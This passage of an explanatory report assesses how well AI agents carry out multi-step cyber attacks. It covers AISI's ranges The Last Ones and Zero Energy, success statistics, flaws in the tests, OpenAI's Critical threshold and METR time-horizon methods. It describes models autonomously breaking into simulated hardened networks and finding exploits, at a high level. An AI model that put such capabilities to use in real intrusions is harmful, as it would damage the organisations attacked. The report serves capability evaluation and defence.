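Models can rank differently on the two scores. Suppose Model A stops at step 24 in all ten attempts, while Model B completes the range four times and stops at step 10 in the other six. Model A has the higher average, 24 steps against 18.8, but it never reaches the database. An attacker who could tolerate a few failed attempts would choose Model B.

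Mythos Preview's results followed a similar but less extreme pattern. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. The three complete attempts account for 96 of those, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or roughly 18 each. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, so Mythos Preview's failed attempts got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6 typically did. Most of Mythos Preview's six-step lead came from the three attempts it completed.

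Until a model can finish the attack, the average number of steps completed is more useful than the number of completions. GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 both had no completions, so counting only completions would miss the progress between them. But the average gives every step equal credit, even though some steps may take a model only a few actions and others may stop most models. Going from 20 steps to 22 might require a skill the model lacks, even if going from 10 to 12 was trivial.

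A small improvement in reliability can also sharply raise the share of attempts a model completes. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of each other, a model would need to pass each one 96.3% of the time to complete 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% of the time to complete 60%. These percentages aren't estimates for Mythos Preview, but they show why the newer checkpoint could complete twice as many attempts without being twice as skilled.

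### What ten attempts can support

A single genuine completion shows that a model can carry out this attack without human help, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals, which are roughly the range of true success rates consistent with each result, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Model | Full completions | 95% confidence interval | Source |
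|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | AISI |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% | Axios |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | AISI |
| GPT-5.5, second report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | AISI |

These intervals are so wide that they all overlap. Even Opus 4.6's ten failures don't prove that it can't complete the range, because a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

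The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the earlier one in three of ten, but that difference alone is weak evidence that the newer one is stronger. If both had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint probably is stronger, since it also completed a range that the earlier one couldn't.

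More attempts, each using up to 100 million tokens, would narrow these intervals. But all of the attempts take place on the same network. A thousand attempts would give a very precise success rate for The Last Ones but provide little evidence about how a model would perform against a company whose machines are connected differently. Testers need to use more networks to learn how well a model performs on networks in general.

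### Results from other testers

Few organisations outside AISI have published comparable results. Hack The Box, a security training company, launched its own range for AI agents in December 2025. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) gives figures from a contest the company held that April. AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges and did about as well as 403 human teams on the simple, one-step problems, but the humans did far better on the final multi-step challenges.

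Hack The Box ran the contest and cited the result while promoting its own product, so the contest is not an independent test of the range. It also took place a year before Mythos Preview, so it is not evidence that humans are still far ahead. But the result does fit AISI's finding that linking steps together is a separate ability that models acquired later.

Irregular's long scenarios are a closer comparison. Irregular says they test whether a model can carry out an attack from end to end, including planning, adapting and recovering when something fails partway. As described earlier, GPT-6 Astra too was much better at completing these attacks eventually than at completing them every time. Irregular doesn't develop the models it tests, but it worked with AISI on the study of The Last Ones, so the two may share some assumptions about what a realistic attack looks like.

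### What a planted route makes easier

Like a narrow task, The Last Ones always has a way through, so a model that gets stuck is always right to keep looking. At the real Oxmere, an attacker might spend weeks on a part of the network that leads nowhere, because nobody made sure there was a way through.

The attack route also covers much of the network. The attack has 32 steps and the network has only about 20 machines, so a model that picks a machine at random has a good chance of finding something that matters. In a company with 5,000 machines, most of what an attacker finds would be useless, and the hard part might be working out which few discoveries are worth pursuing. The Last Ones tests this judgement only on a small scale.

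The weaknesses in a range may also be easier than those in a real network. A designer has to plant flaws that an expert could find and exploit in a reasonable time, or the range would be useless as a test. Some real flaws are easier than anything a designer would include, such as an administrator password unchanged since installation, but others are too hard for almost anyone.

A planted route can make an attack harder in one respect, because the steps form a sequence and a model that can't complete step 12 may have no other way to reach step 13. A real network sometimes has several routes to the same database, most of them accidental, and an attacker who fails on one can try another. A model that gets stuck on The Last Ones might therefore succeed against a real company that has an easier way in.

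AISI concluded from the first completions that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once it had access to the network. Because the range also lacks defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

AISI has since built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

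## Can AI agents break into hardened networks?

The Last Ones was weakly defended, so a success there showed little about better-protected companies. Zero Energy more closely resembles such a company's network. It is hardened, meaning it has strong security controls and no deliberate weakness. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed. But the network turned out to have a setup error and lacked some protections that a real company might have, so the result needs careful interpretation.

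### Looking for a route that may not exist

In The Last Ones, a model has to find and follow the route that AISI built. In a network without a planted route, nobody knows in advance whether any path leads to the goal, so the model has to find that out too.

That makes persistence a harder decision. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Oxmere's network has a usable route, and that a week of searching would find it half the time if it exists. The chance that a route exists falls to 33% after one fruitless week and 11% after three. On a range with a planted route, it stays at 100%. A real attacker therefore has good reason to give up eventually and try another company. A model on Zero Energy might still guess that its testers wouldn't set it an impossible task.

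Removing the route also makes failures harder to interpret. If every model had failed on Zero Energy, AISI couldn't have told whether the models were weak or the network was secure. One model got through, which showed that at least one route existed and made the other models' failures more informative.

Scoring also becomes cruder when testers don't know the attack route, because they can't define partial progress in advance. AISI could divide The Last Ones into 32 steps because it knew the route.

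A network with no planted weaknesses may still have undiscovered software flaws or mistakes in its setup.

### What AISI built

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, network management, and research and development. Each group has its own accounts and administrators. If Oxmere separated its office and warehouse systems this way, an office administrator's password alone wouldn't let an intruder run the warehouse.

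The other controls protect accounts, machines and the traffic between them:

- Single sign-on has staff log in through one central service, which can apply the same checks everywhere.
- Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation. This makes it less likely that they will leave a powerful credential on an ordinary machine, as the technician did on Oxmere's web server.
- Signing or encrypting internal traffic makes it harder for an intruder to alter or read messages between machines.
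- Endpoint protection is software on individual machines that looks for malicious activity and tries to block it.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network was threat-modelled and its security design reviewed. Threat modelling means working out how an attacker might approach a system and checking which controls stand in the way. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary. Such a review checks the plan, so it may miss mistakes made while building the network.

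The models' only goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research group. To prove they had done so, they had to produce a reusable credential for that group's main administrator account. They started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details. AISI told them the goal but gave them no hints.

### The December results

| Model | Runs solved | 95% confidence interval | Median time | Median cost |
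|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, so leaving it out is reasonable. Counting it as a failure would lower the bottom of the confidence interval to about 62%, still far above GPT-5.6 Sol's record.

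Both Astra models solved every completed run, so comparing them on this task requires looking at time and cost instead of pass rates. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra's and cost 61% less. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. These running times don't show how long a human expert would need.

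GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI allowed for each attempt on The Last Ones. A larger token budget alone therefore can't explain why it succeeded on the harder network. At such a low price, few serious attackers would struggle to pay for a run, but they would find it much harder to get such a model without its safeguards.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. It had already raised its forecasts of cyber capability repeatedly during the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Test designers can evidently misjudge how long a test will remain unsolved, even when they know that models are improving quickly.

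### How the models worked

The Astra models approached the attack much as a security researcher might. They formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built tools or repaired existing ones. The work drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals, and cryptography.

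For example, suppose a server rejects everything the agent sends. The server might accept requests only from certain machines, or the agent might have formatted its requests incorrectly. The agent can send a request that should work under one explanation and fail under the other, then use the reply to choose its next experiment. If no existing program can send that request, the agent has to write one.

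AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges, and Help Net Security reports that the institute takes it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. Some of the change may come from the range, since a model has less need to experiment when the designer has planted a route. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so the range can't be the whole explanation.

Diario TI reports that the models also used experimental tactics that were new to AISI. Those tactics may be familiar to other security researchers. A model that reinvents an established method has still solved a hard problem, but defenders might already know how to block that method.

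### Flaws in the test

The most serious flaw was the setup error, which AISI's own review missed. It let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into the network's outer machines, though they still had no credentials. In effect, the test started from assumed compromise, as The Last Ones did. At Oxmere, this would be like skipping the supplier website. The results therefore don't include a success rate for breaking in from outside.

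The error also weakens the claim that the models defeated a reviewed design. The design that the NCSC reviewed was meant to stop outsiders from reaching those internal systems directly, but the network that the models attacked let them do so. Real networks contain setup errors too, so the break-in isn't artificial. But every run contained the same error, so more runs would not have shown how often, if ever, the models could solve the network that AISI meant to build.

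Some Windows protections were also off because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. One of them shields stored credentials from an intruder who has already taken over a computer. Attackers often use stolen credentials to move through a network, so parts of the attack may have been easier than at a company with this protection on, unless the models obtained their credentials some other way.

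The network's software also dated from before September 2026. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the network lacked about two months of security fixes. A company that kept its systems up to date might have closed some of the weaknesses the models used. A successful run also doesn't by itself show that the model found a zero-day, since a fix may already have existed. But the models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up flaws made public since their training.

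Zero Energy's network is small, which makes the attacker's task easier because there are fewer places to search. But it has no real users to deceive, and it lacks the forgotten accounts and ageing systems that build up in a real company and often give an attacker an easier way in. The network also runs entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI calls unusual today. Most organisations use cloud services to manage identities and security, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on their networks.

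The goal was also narrow. The models had to obtain an administrator's credential, but they didn't have to use it to find valuable research, copy the files or keep their access for months. This limitation matters less than the setup error, because an attacker who controls the research systems has already done much of the difficult work.

AISI also ran the models without their cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network.

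Despite these flaws, the NCSC thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, writes in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also warns against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

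### Why AISI calls the result a floor

AISI describes its findings as a lower bound on the models' capabilities, partly because the models might do better with better software around them, a larger budget or a person guiding them. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A skilled person might save an agent hours by telling it that an approach wouldn't work.

AISI also says that the models' experiments, a new behaviour, lead it to believe that their capabilities "likely exceed" what it has reported. A model that can work out how an unfamiliar system behaves may be able to do the same on other networks, though only tests on those networks can confirm that. The perfect scores also suggest that the models can do more than AISI has reported, as perfect scores do on any saturated test.

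"Floor" here means that the models can do at least this much on this network, which has a setup error and lacks some protections. It isn't a minimum success rate against hardened companies. If the error were fixed and the protections added, the success rate might well fall, even with more tokens and better tools.

### What "fully hardened" means

Irregular's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in September seems to conflict with AISI's result. Irregular concluded that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Three months later, AISI reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in all 11 attempts.

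Most of the difference probably comes from what the two organisations tested. FrontierCyber, the part of Irregular's evaluation that uses real software and hardware, consists of 226 separate challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
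| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's predictions are an imperfect guide to which challenges are difficult for models. The failures on the elite challenges still show that some targets were too difficult for GPT-6 Astra under these conditions.

It found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and built an exploit that could run commands with the database server's privileges. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found a way for an app with read-only access to text messages to change or delete them. It also ran its own code through a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web-page code from the rest of the computer. A complete attack on an ordinary browser installation would need a second exploit to get past the sandbox.

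Irregular's evaluation doesn't define "fully hardened", but the browser case suggests it may mean a product with all its normal protections on. Under that definition, the browser didn't qualify, and strictly, Zero Energy wouldn't either, because it had older patches and some of its Windows protections were off. AISI uses "hardened" for a network whose overall design makes attacks difficult, even if not every machine in it is as secure as possible.

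A network also gives an attacker more targets than a single product does. An agent with a 10% chance of breaking into any one machine has an 88% chance of breaking into at least one of 20, if the chances are independent. The real advantage could be much smaller, because machines in the same company often share defences and breaking into one machine isn't the same as reaching the goal. Still, a model that fails against almost every well-protected product could find enough weaknesses to get through a network.

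OpenAI's own tests complicate this comparison. In the expert-led assessments described earlier, GPT-6 Astra got from a hardened browser to the computer underneath, which looks like the complete attack missing from Irregular's browser case. The two tests may have used different browsers or settings, and the experts may have given the model help that it didn't have at Irregular. Without those details, "hardened" is too vague for us to tell which result is more surprising.

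### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI also uses the word "hardened" in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding how dangerous a model's capabilities are and what safeguards the model needs. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days of all severity levels and build working exploits for them, in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out new strategies for whole attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

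On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

Most of OpenAI's evidence bears on the exploit condition. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is only indirect support, because that test uses known flaws. On the newer version, which has 20 recent flaws, OpenAI's score for Astra was 39.0%, according to a blog post by the company noze. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, the score can't be a simple count of the flaws Astra exploited and is probably an average over several attempts. It suggests that Astra was far from reliable even when the flaws were known. The two zero-days that Astra found along the way are more relevant, as are the expert-led assessments,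 in which it combined several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, because the published examples cover few products. The term "expert-led" also doesn't specify how much the experts contributed, which matters because the condition allows no human intervention. In its summary, OpenAI uses slightly looser wording, saying that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step".

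Irregular's FrontierCyber results are also relevant to the exploit condition, but they support only part of it. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited zero-days in widely used products, but it failed against the targets Irregular considered fully hardened. Whether those failures count against OpenAI's rating depends on how much protection a system needs for OpenAI to consider it hardened.

Zero Energy is evidence about the attack condition, for which OpenAI had published much less evidence. AISI gave the models a high-level goal, and they worked out how to get through a hardened network without help. According to ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*, the institute says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating. Meeting either condition is enough for that rating, so it could be right even if Irregular's findings ruled out the exploit condition.

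The match isn't exact, though. The setup error let the models skip the break-in from outside, so they didn't carry out the whole attack. It also isn't clear that their strategies were new to anyone other than AISI. AISI plans to isolate the network better and run the next version from two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. Success from the outside position would match the attack condition much more closely.

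## Why is the length of a task used as a measure of attack complexity?

GPT-6 Astra's results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and Zero Energy can't be put on one scale, because each result depends on what the testers chose to include. Researchers therefore often report a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human.

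Almost any task takes a person some amount of time, so researchers can use human time to compare very different kinds of work. Ord (2025) calls it a "common currency" in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* The measure is also easy to explain. Peters, a software engineer who has applied the method to cyber attacks, argues that a benchmark score means little to policymakers, but that they can understand a claim that a model succeeds half the time at attack tasks that take a person six minutes.

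### From test results to a time horizon

METR introduced the method in Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It requires tasks of widely varying length. METR used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task was to identify which of four files was a particular type of program. A 56-minute task was to write a program to convert data from one format to another.

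Skilled people attempt the tasks, and the researchers take the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary average would. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

The model then attempts each task several times (about eight in METR's study). Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark based on what people achieved.

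Next, the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. They plot success against the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same increase as going from 10 hours to 20. The formula is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here, p(t) is the predicted chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, b, determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of h and b that best match the model's results.

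Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of three hours and a slope of 0.6. For an 80% chance of success, b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 halvings below three hours, or about 36 minutes. The same curve gives a prediction for any other length:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 36 minutes | 80% |
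| 1.5 hours | 65% |
| 3 hours | 50% |
| 6 hours | 35% |
| 12 hours | 23% |
| 24 hours | 14% |

This model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the slope were 1.2 instead, the 80% horizon would be 81 minutes. Two models can therefore have the same 50% horizon but differ a lot in how reliably they do shorter tasks.

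The formula also gives this model a 99% horizon of about 53 seconds, but that figure is nearly useless. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Very long horizons are also hard to measure, because the curve needs failures as well as successes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ran out. METR estimated its 50% horizon on software tasks at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Estimates of long horizons are also more sensitive to details of the analysis. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, recent models' estimated 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier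 models' changed less (METR, 2026).

### Why longer tasks should be harder

The main argument for using length is that longer tasks usually contain more steps that depend on each other. The table below, like the earlier 30-step example, assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent, and that failing any one ends the attempt.

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Number of steps at which success falls to 50% |
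|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | About 14 |
| 97% | 38% | About 23 |
| 99% | 72% | About 69 |

If a model's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 99%, it can attempt an attack about five times as long with the same chance of success. This may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra improved much more on Irregular's long scenarios than on its single tasks.

Ord turned this argument into a simple model of METR's results. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. The chance of success then falls with task length like radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

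Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. But the curves differ away from the 50% point. For a model with a three-hour horizon, Ord's curve predicts 25% success on six-hour tasks and an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, while the logistic curve in the example above predicts 35% and 36 minutes. A prediction of how a model will do on much longer attacks therefore depends on the choice of curve as well as on the 50% horizon.

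### Agents that recover from mistakes

Real agents can often retry a failed step. If an agent has a 95% chance of passing each of 32 steps, repairing half of its failures raises its chance of finishing from 19% to 44%. So an agent that gets better at recovering from failures can become capable of much longer attacks, even if it gets no better at passing each step on the first try.

Kwa and colleagues found signs of this kind of improvement in the records of failed attempts. An early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures. OpenAI's later o1 model did so in only two of 32, although it gave up too soon in 16, compared with eight for GPT-4. The comparison isn't entirely fair to o1, because it solved more tasks and so its failures were on harder ones.

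If agents recover well from mistakes, their success rate should fall more slowly with task length than Ord's model predicts, as it does for people. The people in METR's study succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been good at correcting their mistakes, but Ord points out that mixing strong and weak participants could produce the same pattern.

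According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord has since concluded that AI agents' failure rates also fall as a task goes on. Zhao shows that a horizon curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the rest. Its overall success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. If the failure rate were constant and the same for every task, 72% at one hour would fall to 4% at ten hours. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable as a task goes on, even though its failure rate on each task is constant.

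Repeated runs can help tell the two explanations apart. Suppose a model succeeds in half of its runs on tasks of a certain length. If the tasks are all equally hard for it, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, two runs of the same task will both succeed half the time.

Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data. For five leading models in METR's original release, the results were evidence against a constant or falling average failure rate, under assumptions that can't be checked against the data. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Even the clearer result from the original release could mean either that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, or that the time a human needs is only a loose guide to how hard a task is for an agent.

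### Steps that stop most attempts

The argument from many dependent steps is weaker when one or two steps cause most of the failures, and length is then a poor measure of an attack's difficulty. Suppose an attack has 30 easy steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, and two hard ones, each with a 45% chance. A model will complete it about 20% of the time, almost the same as if all 32 steps had a 95% chance. Ten more easy steps would lower the chance of finishing only to 19%, while ten more steps at 95% in the uniform attack would lower it to 12%.

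Testers can tell these cases apart by recording where each attempt ends. If every step had a 95% chance of success, no single step would stop more than 5% of attempts. In the other case, the first hard step would stop more than half. GLM-5.2's attempts on The Last Ones stalled after step 11, which suggests a particular obstacle rather than an accumulation of mistakes, though this is only one model on one range.

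The time a human expert needs to complete an attack reflects difficult steps better than a count of steps does. A step that takes an expert four hours adds 48 times as much to the length of an attack as one that takes five minutes. But this helps only if models tend to fail at the same steps that take people a long time.

Cyber time horizons mostly avoid this problem because they aren't based on multi-stage attacks. AISI calculated its horizons from narrow tasks because it had only two cyber ranges when it published the horizons in May 2026. A model with a 20-hour horizon on these tasks can solve long, self-contained problems, but it might still fail a 20-hour attack across a network.

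### Where the human times come from

Timing people is the most reliable method, but it is slow and expensive. METR's original study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. It had timings for 148 tasks and used researchers' estimates for another 21. The participants had about five years' experience on average, and most earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other participants' times.

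Measuring a task's length only from successful attempts can make it look shorter than it is. If one person finishes in four hours and two others give up after eight, the task counts as a four-hour task. On METR's longest tasks, people often failed more than half the time, so Kwa and colleagues think they probably underestimated both the length of those tasks and the models' time horizons. Some of the failures are weak evidence of difficulty, though, because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on.

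Familiarity with the work can matter even more. When METR gave contractors a few problems from its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results matched what METR would have expected from the contractors' times, not the staff's. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. That comparison suits cyber attacks better than it suits most office work, because an outside attacker doesn't know Oxmere's network either.

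Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its times on a very small and biased sample of people. This is a good reason to doubt the exact number of hours in a horizon, but it matters less when comparing models. If everyone METR hired took twice as long as a typical professional, every model's horizon would be twice as long, and the models' ranking would stay the same.

Errors in estimated task length distort the measured rate of improvement more when they affect short and long tasks differently. Software specialists who labelled a popular set of coding problems estimated that some would take less than 15 minutes. METR had contractors try four of these, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The labels for longer tasks were much closer to the actual times. Using the labels would make older models, which mostly solve easy tasks, look worse than they are, and so exaggerate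 how quickly models have improved.

Testers still depend on estimates where timing people would cost too much. AISI has timed experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and uses expert estimates for the others. It has only a few timings for its six longest tasks, which matter most for the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, moves further in this direction by adding tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

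Security competitions provide a third source, because they record how long the first team took to solve each challenge. Peters used these records for the Cybench tasks, the longest of which took 25 hours. But the records don't show how much labour a solution required. If a team of five submits a solution three hours after the start, that could mean 15 hours of labour if all five worked on it throughout, or 30 minutes if one person began it half an hour before submitting. The first team to finish is also likely to be unusually good. Peters thinks this could explain much of the gap between the six-minute 50% horizon he found for the best models of mid-2025 and the roughly one hour METR had found on software tasks.

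Peters had no such records for his other four sets of tasks, so he estimated the times, often with an AI model's help. He isn't a security professional, and he later planned to pay one for better estimates.

Estimates for whole attacks are just as uncertain. One publication estimated that The Last Ones would take an expert about 14 hours, and a later one estimated 20. The difference is only about half a doubling on a logarithmic scale, and the formula would give the model in the earlier example a 21% chance of success on a 14-hour task and a 16% chance on a 20-hour one. But the difference matters when judging when a model's horizon has become long enough for the range, because a 16-hour horizon would be long enough by the first estimate but not by the second.

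### Short tasks that are hard and long tasks that are easy

Some tasks that are easy for people are difficult for AI models, and vice versa. In one of METR's internal problems, a member of staff added simple comments to ten files in less than five minutes, but the models failed in all 30 attempts. By contrast, models can search a long document in moments, while a person might need days. The research group Epoch AI asks why people still write so many of their own emails, most of which take much less than an hour, if models can do hour-long tasks.

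Length still predicts success fairly well across METR's whole set of tasks, accounting for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rate. But those tasks ranged from seconds to many hours, and length may not be much use for comparing tasks of similar length. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

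This makes it risky to treat a horizon as the odds that a particular attack will succeed. The table above gives a model with a three-hour horizon a 14% chance on a 24-hour task. As with a suite average, that could mean the model occasionally succeeds on every such task, in which case more attempts would help, or that it always succeeds on a few and never on the rest. METR's data lies between these extremes but closer to the second than one might expect. In an analysis that Zhao cites, 83% of sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

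Horizons also vary by subject. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer, and found similar growth but very different horizons. A horizon measured on software is therefore weak evidence of how long an attack the same model could complete. Even within one subject, a few unusual tasks can have a large effect on the measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that included the horizons of the leading models of 2025.

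Task length is easiest to defend as a measure of large differences between models. On the same tasks, a model with a horizon of ten hours is almost certainly more capable than one with a horizon of ten minutes, but a model with a horizon of four hours may be no more capable than one with a horizon of three.

### Long work that isn't complex

Some work takes a long time only because there is a lot of it. Checking 1,000 machines for out-of-date software might take someone a week, but each check is simple and doesn't depend on the others. METR tries to exclude such work by requiring tasks that can't easily be split into independent parts. It counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

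A multi-stage attack mostly meets this requirement, because an attacker can't use a credential before finding it. But it can still include tedious work. If an expert needs 20 hours to attack Oxmere and spends 12 of them searching files for a password, several agents could divide the files between them and finish the search in minutes. The remaining eight hours would be a better measure of how hard the attack is for AI, but the 20-hour total doesn't show how much of the work can be divided this way.

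### Human time and clock time

METR (2026) describes a horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace at a given success rate. A 20-hour horizon therefore means that a model can replace 20 hours of that labour, not that it can work for 20 hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do, so the hours that the Astra models spent on Zero Energy don't measure their horizons.

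The length of a task also differs from the calendar length of an attack. An intruder might spread 20 hours of work on Oxmere's network over six weeks, because it has to wait for an administrator to log in or acts rarely to avoid attention. Defenders who hear that an attack is "20 hours long" shouldn't assume they have 20 hours to stop it.

### Stealth and harm

In METR's tasks, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and little changes unless the agent acts. To measure how less forgiving conditions affect success, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including changing surroundings and irreversible mistakes. Each additional kind lowered average success by about eight percentage points relative to what task length predicted. No task had more than eight of the 16. An attack on a company with a security team would have several of them, so a model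 would probably do worse on it than on a test task of the same length.

Success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and the tidier tasks, so the growth in horizons doesn't come only from unrealistically tidy ones. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows AI completing much shorter pieces of real work than benchmark trends imply. That data covers ordinary work, not attacks, but it supports the view that models can manage only shorter tasks in real conditions.

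A model that can do longer tasks isn't necessarily better at staying hidden. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's long scenarios but barely better on evasion. Testers who want to know whether a model can avoid detection have to measure that separately.

The length of a task also doesn't show how much harm an attack would do. An intruder who finds an unchanged default password might be able to switch off Oxmere's refrigeration in ten minutes and ruin everything in the warehouse, while another might spend 40 hours on an expert attack and obtain only last year's delivery schedules.

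## How fast is the length of attack tasks AI can complete growing?

Published estimates of the doubling time for AI models' cyber time horizons range from 4.7 to 9.8 months. The fastest estimate is also one of the most recent, and two models released soon afterwards did better than it predicted. Some of the spread comes from real changes in the pace of progress, but much of it comes from the researchers' choices.

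### Three groups' estimates

Peters made the first estimate in July 2025, as a self-funded hobby project. He gave each model one attempt at each of 552 tasks from five benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks consist of short command-line exercises, some of which take a person about a second. The other three consist of capture-the-flag challenges, the longest of which took the winning team 25 hours.

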